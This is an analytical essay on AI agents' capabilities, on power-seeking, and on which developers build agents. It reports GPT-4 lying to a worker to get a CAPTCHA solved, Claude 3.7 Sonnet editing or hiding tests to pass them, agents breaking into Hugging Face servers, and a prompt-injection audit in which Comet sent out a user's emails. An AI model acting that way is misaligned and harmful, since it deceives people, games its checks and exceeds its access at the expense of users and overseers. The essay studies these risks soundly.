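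The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

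At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

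The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. METR estimates that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The same proportional increase may not always represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

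In November 2026, METR updated its tests to include much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even on that task, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

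Agents show the same weakness in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal figures with forecasts extrapolated from METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task length was 33 times the length OpenAI observed.

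That comparison is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a professional's job. It's weaker evidence that the agents are harmless, because they are strongest at tasks where they can tell whether they have succeeded, and breaking into a computer is such a task.

These products already have a large effect on AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But people still directed the work. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

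### Planning, and knowing what power is for

Late-2026 agents plan, at least once they have a task. An agent that works for days on a loosely specified engineering job has to divide it up, predict what each change will do, and revise its approach when a prediction fails. Its planning may consist of habits learned in training, but Carlsmith required only that it be close enough to real planning that people can predict the agent's behaviour by treating it as real.

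Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Carlsmith suggested that a system with this trait could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Any leading chatbot can discuss both questions. But he also required the system to use that knowledge when it makes plans, and a model that can write an essay about power may never use what it knows about power while fixing a bug.

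How agents deal with obstacles gives some evidence. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a test in which GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The model approached a worker and said it wasn't a robot and had a vision impairment. A later OpenAI model, o1, broke out of its test environment to repair a test that wasn't working. Persistence alone is weak evidence, since customers want an agent that tries again after a failed click. But in these cases the models also worked out what a person would believe or what access would let them do.

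The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went further. They collected login details and took over computers because they expected both to help with a test. On a small scale, their understanding of power informed their plan. They did this for a bounded task, which makes it hard to argue that an agent without lasting goals has no use for power.

Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in the British exercise, however, looks more like carelessness about what is real than a strategy for hiding ambitions of its own. It often decided on poor grounds that its targets were simulated, and attacked them, whereas a system hiding such ambitions would behave best when it thought someone was watching. But an agent that can suspect a test has one of the abilities it would need to cheat on one, so good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence as models improve.

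Agency also comes in degrees, on at least two scales: how consistently a system acts on its beliefs and goals, and how complex those beliefs and goals are. A thermostat is almost perfectly consistent but has only one belief, about the temperature. People have many beliefs and often contradict themselves. Coding agents are more like people, since they have broad knowledge but forget instructions halfway through a job. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some problems that no earlier public model had solved, but it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research task. An agent this uneven might see that more access would help and never act on it, or act on it in one run out of five.

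### The kind of goal-directedness that sells

The pressure to sell agents might be pushing the labs towards a fairly harmless kind of agency. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argued that "goal-directedness" can mean several things. The kind that the economic argument shows people will pay for is different from the kind the argument about catastrophe needs, which is close to always choosing whatever action best serves a fixed set of preferences. Such a system has a reason to control nearly everything, because nearly everything could eventually affect the outcome.

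Grace imagined a range of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, and a better one also opens the windows. At the other extreme, a system would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace called systems near the simpler end *weak pseudo-agents*, which make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to achieve it. A household robot built from a huge number of fixed reactions might tidy a home reliably, but nothing in its design would push it to become a more thorough optimiser.

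Buyers have reasons to want systems much less goal-directed than a maximiser. Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If systems closer to maximisers cause unpleasant surprises, customers will pay only for as much goal-directedness as is useful to them. But Grace conceded that this amount would probably be more than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer and seller.

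The philosopher David Thorstad also argued, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that although many agents would find power useful, this doesn't show they would pursue it, still less that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. As evidence that AI systems can weigh such things, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

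The argument about degrees of power-seeking is strong, and no incident so far has come close to the catastrophic degree. The evidence from GPT-4o is weak. The simulations with Mythos 5 showed that a model can say an attack would harm real people and still carry it out during a task.

Late-2026 agents also don't fit Grace's description of a weak pseudo-agent very well. Under that description, such a system wouldn't find strange new routes to its goal, but agents trained by trial and error regularly do.

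### An agent that alters its tests

Suppose a company's expense program wrongly ignores tips. An employee claims a taxi fare of 48.00 plus a 10% tip, and the program pays 48.00 instead of 52.80. A test of this calculation checks for 52.80 and fails. A programmer tells a coding agent to make the test suite pass. The agent changes the expected figure in the test to 48.00 and reports that every test passes.

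Anthropic reported this kind of behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card, which *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. The model occasionally cheated on programming tasks, most often by writing code that returned the exact values the tests expected, but sometimes by changing the tests.

The simplest explanation for the altered expense test is that the task was badly specified. The programmer asked for passing tests, and the agent delivered them but misunderstood the purpose of the request, as a literal-minded new employee might. If so, the agent had no aim beyond the request and would have no reason to hide the change.

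It might instead have learned to pursue reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever makes the tests pass, so if the scoring missed some cheats, training strengthened the cheating too. An agent with this habit may understand that the programmer wants employees to get their tips back, but still cheat because the habit is stronger.

A lasting goal could produce the same edit. The agent might want to stay in use, or to win enough trust to get more access, and it would work on the expense program only because passing tests quickly would serve that goal.

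All three explanations predict the changed figure, so we can't use it to tell which is right. It would help if the programmer added that the tests are correct and must not be changed. An agent that had misunderstood would then repair the tip calculation, but one that pursues reward might look for another shortcut, such as code that returns 52.80 whenever the fare is 48.00.

A researcher could test for a lasting goal by offering the agent something that is useful only after the task ends. For example, the agent might find a password that would let its later sessions into the company's server, but saving it might take so long that one test stays broken. An agent whose only goal is to do well on this job should leave the password alone. If it gives up part of its score to save the password, and makes similar sacrifices on unrelated jobs, a lasting goal becomes the best explanation. Leaving the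 password alone is much weaker evidence that the agent has no lasting goal, because an agent with one might suspect a trap.

The published cases mostly fit learned pursuit of reward. Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it moved its hard-coded answers into other files where they were harder to find, which an honest misunderstanding doesn't explain. The Hugging Face agents, which were far more capable, showed the same habit when they went looking for details of a scoring system. Some successes in METR's own measurements also have this problem. According to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. None of this is evidence of a goal that outlasts the task.

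### How weak agency could become strong

A lab might build a strongly agentic system without ever deciding to, through longer tasks, better memory and more training.

The longer an agent's task, the more it gains from resources, continued access and not being interrupted, even if its only goal is to finish the task. Suppose an agent could spend an hour obtaining a second computer that would cut its remaining work by a fifth. On a half-hour task, the computer would save six minutes, far less than the hour spent obtaining it. The agent would break even on a five-hour task and save more than 13 hours overall on a three-day task.

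Each run of an agent loop ends, but an agent that leaves notes can resume its work in a later run, so memory can join short tasks into a long one. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents left messages that helped others continue, so the effort could outlast any single agent's run. A user can also set a task that never ends, such as keeping a company's software working, which gives the agent a lasting goal even though a person supplied it.

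Training is the least visible route. To sell agents that work for days, a lab has to reward models for pursuing an aim for that long and getting past obstacles. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that such training makes models more driven. Even if it does, that doesn't settle what they become driven towards. Grace also doubted that a system with inconsistent preferences would make itself coherent by adjusting them. A system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices the problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences still run in a circle.

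If these changes accumulate gradually, no single release will look like the point where a tool-like assistant became something else. METR's time horizons have grown without an obvious break at any one model. The labs' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon or speeding up research, so a model could acquire a lasting goal without crossing any of them.

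Against this, people can argue that weak and strong agency differ in kind. A weak agent's goal comes from its user and expires. Grace observed that someone absorbed in a timed chess game shouldn't use their time to gather resources for becoming a better player. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would just delay the delivery. Drexler's bounded services rest on a similar idea. On this view, if the user can also stop the agent at any point, giving it a longer task doesn't make it a strong agent.

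Bounded goals limit how much power an agent has reason to seek, and for how long. An agent that breaks into a server to pass a test has no use for the server after the test, whereas an agent with a lasting goal would have reason to keep it. This difference supports the claim that no leading lab has yet sold a strongly agentic system. But the July attack shows that a bounded task can still lead an agent to take over other people's computers. User control is also weaker protection than it sounds, because the labs have been removing approval steps and users have been choosing to do without them.

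The boundary holds only if somebody maintains it. A lab could refuse to sell agents for tasks with no end point, let users read and erase everything an agent carries from one task to the next, and bar agents from acquiring accounts or computers nobody asked them to get. Each limit would make an agent less useful for the long, unattended jobs the labs now advertise.

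## Whether agent-building was left to less careful developers

The last part of the expectation was that strongly agentic systems would come first from less careful developers. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody has built such a system yet, so we can't check who was first. But this also suggested that careful companies would leave agent-building to others, and we can check that against the agents that already exist.

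AutoGPT and the other hobbyist agents of 2023 are only a loose example of agent-building being left to less careful developers, since they ran on OpenAI's models. By the end of 2025, agents were common enough for researchers to survey them.

### A survey of thirty agents

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues selected the 30 of 95 candidate agents that met their criteria for agency, prominence and ease of use. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price, the model behind it, when it asks for approval and who has tested it. They used only public information up to 31 December 2025 and ran no tests of their own. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

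This method can't show what share of all agents comes from the leading labs. The Index favours well-known products from large companies, while another directory lists more than 600 agents. The Index also leaves out systems that companies use only internally. It is much better evidence of what prominent agents are made of and what their developers disclose.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have more than one product in the AI Agent Index, so they didn't leave agent-building to others. According to the Index's *Further Details*, only the leading labs and Chinese developers run their own models, and most of the remaining agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

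HubSpot, for example, sells marketing and customer-service software, and its Breeze product lets a business create an agent by filling in a template. The agent runs on OpenAI's models. Its actions need approval by default, but the business can change that, and an agent that starts automatically can work without any approval. OpenAI trains the model, HubSpot writes the scaffold, and the customer decides how closely to supervise the agent, so none of them controls all of it.

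The labs supply other parts too. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside software and data. Anthropic compares it to a USB-C port because one kind of connection works with many products. OpenAI and Google have published the scaffolds of their coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, which other programmers can study and adapt.

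Many agents rely on the same few models, so they share those models' faults. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer warned that a safety regression in one model "could cascade across hundreds of AI agents". He added that having fewer models to check makes evaluation and monitoring easier.

The leading labs have some power over careless developers who build agents on their models. A lab can refuse to serve a company whose agent keeps causing harm, or train the model to resist an attack that the company never considered. This power is limited because nine of the 13 business platforms in the Index let customers choose among several providers' models, and a lab can't cut off a developer that has its own model or has downloaded an open-weight one.

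### What the builders disclose

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks tested, the results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents.

Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while Manus and the agent from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, each had it in only one. Only four agents, all from the leading labs, had their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The Index judged that 13 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

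A system card for the underlying model might report how often the model refuses to help with fraud, but an employee can't learn from it whether a particular expense agent will pause before submitting a claim. That also depends on the scaffold and the product's settings.

Disclosure is different from safety, however. The Index records whether information exists, regardless of what it shows. A developer can have an entry under known incidents because something went wrong, and Claude Code is one of eight agents with reported incidents or security concerns. Benchmark scores may show only that an agent is capable. A large company also has more staff than a start-up to write safety documents.

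An empty field doesn't prove that a developer did nothing. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues cautioned that the others might have unpublished ones. Disclosure helps outsiders find problems and compare products, but Anthropic's record in 2026 shows that it doesn't prevent accidents.

### ChatGPT agent and Comet

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released a browser called Comet eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Both could shop and fill in forms for a user, but their safeguards differed considerably.

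| | ChatGPT agent | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 17 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Autonomy level in the Index | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| Approval | Before purchases, emails and similar steps | None observed by the Index; Perplexity announced requests before logins and purchases in November 2025 |
| Where it worked | A virtual computer hosted by OpenAI | The user's own browser |
| Outside testing | Disclosed at launch | Done before launch, disclosed in February 2026 |

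OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that called for it. For critical actions, such as payments and important messages, it did so 99.9% to 100% of the time. The agent also kept Operator's watch mode.

The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, by contrast, says the Index's researchers had never encountered a request for approval. A user could stop Comet but had little opportunity to guide it during a task. The entry may have been out of date by the Index's cutoff. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* describes an update that made Comet ask before logging in or making a purchase.

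Perplexity was adding approval requests while Anthropic was reducing their frequency in its own browser agent, so we can't permanently rank developers by how often these requests appear.

The Index found no outside testing of Comet either, but there had been some. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) revealed that Perplexity had hired the security firm before launch. In April 2025, the firm's testers built web pages that could steal a user's emails if the user asked Comet to summarise the pages. One page was disguised as a security check and instructed Comet to copy text from a link for verification. The link led to the user's Gmail account, and Comet copied the emails and sent them to the testers.

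Another page carried a warning that Comet might be shut down if it failed. The warning worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled several words. When they corrected the spelling, Comet identified it as fraudulent. Developers therefore can't find every weakness by thinking through what a sensible attacker would write.

Perplexity's security lead said the audit had helped the company close these gaps before release. The audit was a real precaution, although customers couldn't have known about it from public records. After launch, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that hidden instructions in web pages could still hijack Comet. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's security team as calling prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", and OpenAI said much the same two months later.

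OpenAI published more, including results in which its new product did worse than its old one. In tests of attacks meant to make the agent find and send out private data, ChatGPT agent's model resisted 67%, compared with 75% for the upgraded Operator. It also refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with Operator's 98%. To reduce the danger, OpenAI added automatic monitors, restricted the terminal's network access and turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent. Security firms tested the agent for prompt injection, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested its biological capabilities.

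*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the system card and OpenAI's precautionary rating for biological risk. This praise concerns biology, where OpenAI was most cautious, and is little evidence of whether the agent would protect someone's email.

ChatGPT agent signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from, whereas Comet reportedly looked like an ordinary Chrome user. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping feature and won an injunction, which Perplexity got overturned in August 2026, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). The next month, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its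 store, so start-ups aren't the only companies in conflict with websites over agents.

OpenAI was more careful than Perplexity in most of the ways outsiders can check, but both companies thought they could release a browser agent before anyone had solved prompt injection.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is closer to the old picture of an agent built outside the careful companies. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software engineer, began it as a personal project in November 2025. It became popular as Clawdbot, was briefly called Moltbot, and got its present name in January 2026. Willison noted that within three months it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

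A user installs OpenClaw on a computer and sends it messages through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a program called the gateway sends the message, the chat history and a list of permitted tools to a language model, and OpenClaw can then write code and run programs on the user's computer. Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger was fascinated by OpenClaw's ability to solve problems he hadn't programmed it for, such as transcribing voice messages.

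The same freedom makes OpenClaw risky. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) called such agents "highly capable yet insecure by default". They read material from untrusted sources, act without supervision, accept add-ons from other people and have extensive access to the user's computer. Each of these is a risk on its own, and together they can let a stranger take control of the computer by sending a message. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) noted that OpenClaw lacked the safeguards a large organisation would expect.

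Steinberger didn't have to train a model to build OpenClaw. Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger* describes the agent as model-agnostic, so users can connect it to Claude, one of OpenAI's models or an open-weight model. One programmer could create a popular agent within months because other companies had already done the expensive work of training the models, much as Karnofsky's two sets of instructions implied.

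OpenClaw didn't stay separate from the leading labs for long. On 15 February 2026, OpenAI announced it was hiring Steinberger to work on personal agents. OpenClaw would move to a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's continuing support, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on server costs, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also approached him. He told Fortune that he chose OpenAI for access to the "latest toys".

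OpenAI may help make OpenClaw safer, since it has security staff and experience with agents that a hobbyist lacks. But it didn't have to start a risky project itself to benefit from one. Outsiders can try an idea with few safeguards, and a leading lab can hire the developer if people like the result. Companies also often copy or adapt influential open-source agents for their own products, as *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* observes.

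Careful and careless developers thus use many of the same models and ideas, and differ more in their safeguards than in whether they build agents. None of the products here is strongly agentic, so the prediction about strong agents could still come true, but that looks unlikely. If strong agency develops through longer tasks, better memory and more training, it will probably appear first at the companies with the most capable models and the most computing power.

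An outsider could still build a strongly agentic system first by removing limits that the leading labs keep, for example by giving an open-weight model a permanent goal, a bank account and no approval steps. But this would work only if the model could plan well over long periods, and the leading labs generally reach new levels of ability first.

### The risk argument without the spreading step

When people expected leading labs to build only tools, their argument for risk needed an extra step:

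1. The leading labs build tools that greatly speed up AI research.
2. That research capacity spreads to a less careful developer.
3. The developer uses it to build a strongly agentic system.
4. The system seeks power, and its developer fails to control it.

If a leading lab builds the strongly agentic system itself, the danger doesn't depend on its methods spreading to other developers. The lab already has the research capacity, and its internal use of agents shows that it can also use them to build better ones. The danger may also arrive sooner, because outsiders need time to obtain the leaders' methods or catch up.

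The calculation below shows how this changes the total risk. **All its probabilities are invented for illustration** and refer to a fixed period, such as the next ten years.

Suppose the leading labs build only tools. There is a 50% chance that their research capacity spreads to a careless developer. If it does, there is a 40% chance that the developer builds a strongly agentic system, and a 20% chance that such a system causes a catastrophe. The risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%.

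Now suppose the leading labs build agents too. They have the same 40% chance of producing a strongly agentic system, but their safeguards are four times as good, so such a system has only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their risk of causing a catastrophe is therefore 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. If the two routes are independent, the chance of a catastrophe through at least one is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98), or about 5.9%.

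The leaders' agents could also raise or lower the risk from outsiders. They might supply outsiders with models and scaffolds, which could raise the chance of spreading from 50% to 80%. Or they might help everyone else build better defences, which could lower the chance of an outsider's system causing a catastrophe from 20% to 8%.

| Invented scenario | Risk from outsiders | Risk from leaders | Total |
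|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders build only tools | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Leaders build agents; outsiders unaffected | 4.0% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Leaders build agents and help outsiders catch up | 6.4% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Leaders build agents and improve everyone's defences | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

The leaders have the same good safeguards in the last three rows, but the total risk can still rise or fall. It would stay at 4% only if their work cut the risk from outsiders roughly in half. If the leaders' safeguards were no better than the outsiders', their own route would carry a risk of 8%, twice the original total, because it does not include the 50% chance that nothing spreads.

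The example is too simple in at least one respect. The routes wouldn't be fully independent, because many agents share the same few models. A flaw in one model could cause failures both at the lab that trained it and at the companies that rent it.

### What follows for the risk

One conclusion is that a catastrophe no longer requires a reckless outsider. Protecting models from theft and limiting what careless developers can obtain would still help, but wouldn't prevent a failure inside a leading lab. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so the attack didn't depend on an outsider stealing a model or copying a method. Anyone who trusted the leading labs to hold back should now give much more attention to how those labs train, test and monitor their agents.

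The more hopeful conclusion is that the first powerful agents will appear where safeguards and scrutiny are strongest. The leading labs have security teams and safety frameworks, and they publish more than most of their competitors. Because there are only a few of them, governments and outside evaluators know which companies to examine. If someone is going to build a strongly agentic system, it might be better for OpenAI or Anthropic to encounter its problems first than for a developer that publishes nothing and has nobody watching for them.

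Both conclusions can be true, because a careful lab can be safer than a careless one and still add a risk that wouldn't exist if it had stayed with tools. The hopeful conclusion is better supported for products than for research. Staufer and colleagues pointed out that systems inside the leading labs are much more opaque than the products in their Index, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's most capable agents had less monitoring and fewer safeguards than the agents it sold to customers.

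A lab usually trains and tests a new model for some time before releasing it. If the model became strongly agentic during that period, an approval step in the finished product would come too late. Outside evaluators would need access during training, and the lab would need to monitor its experiments at least as closely as its products.
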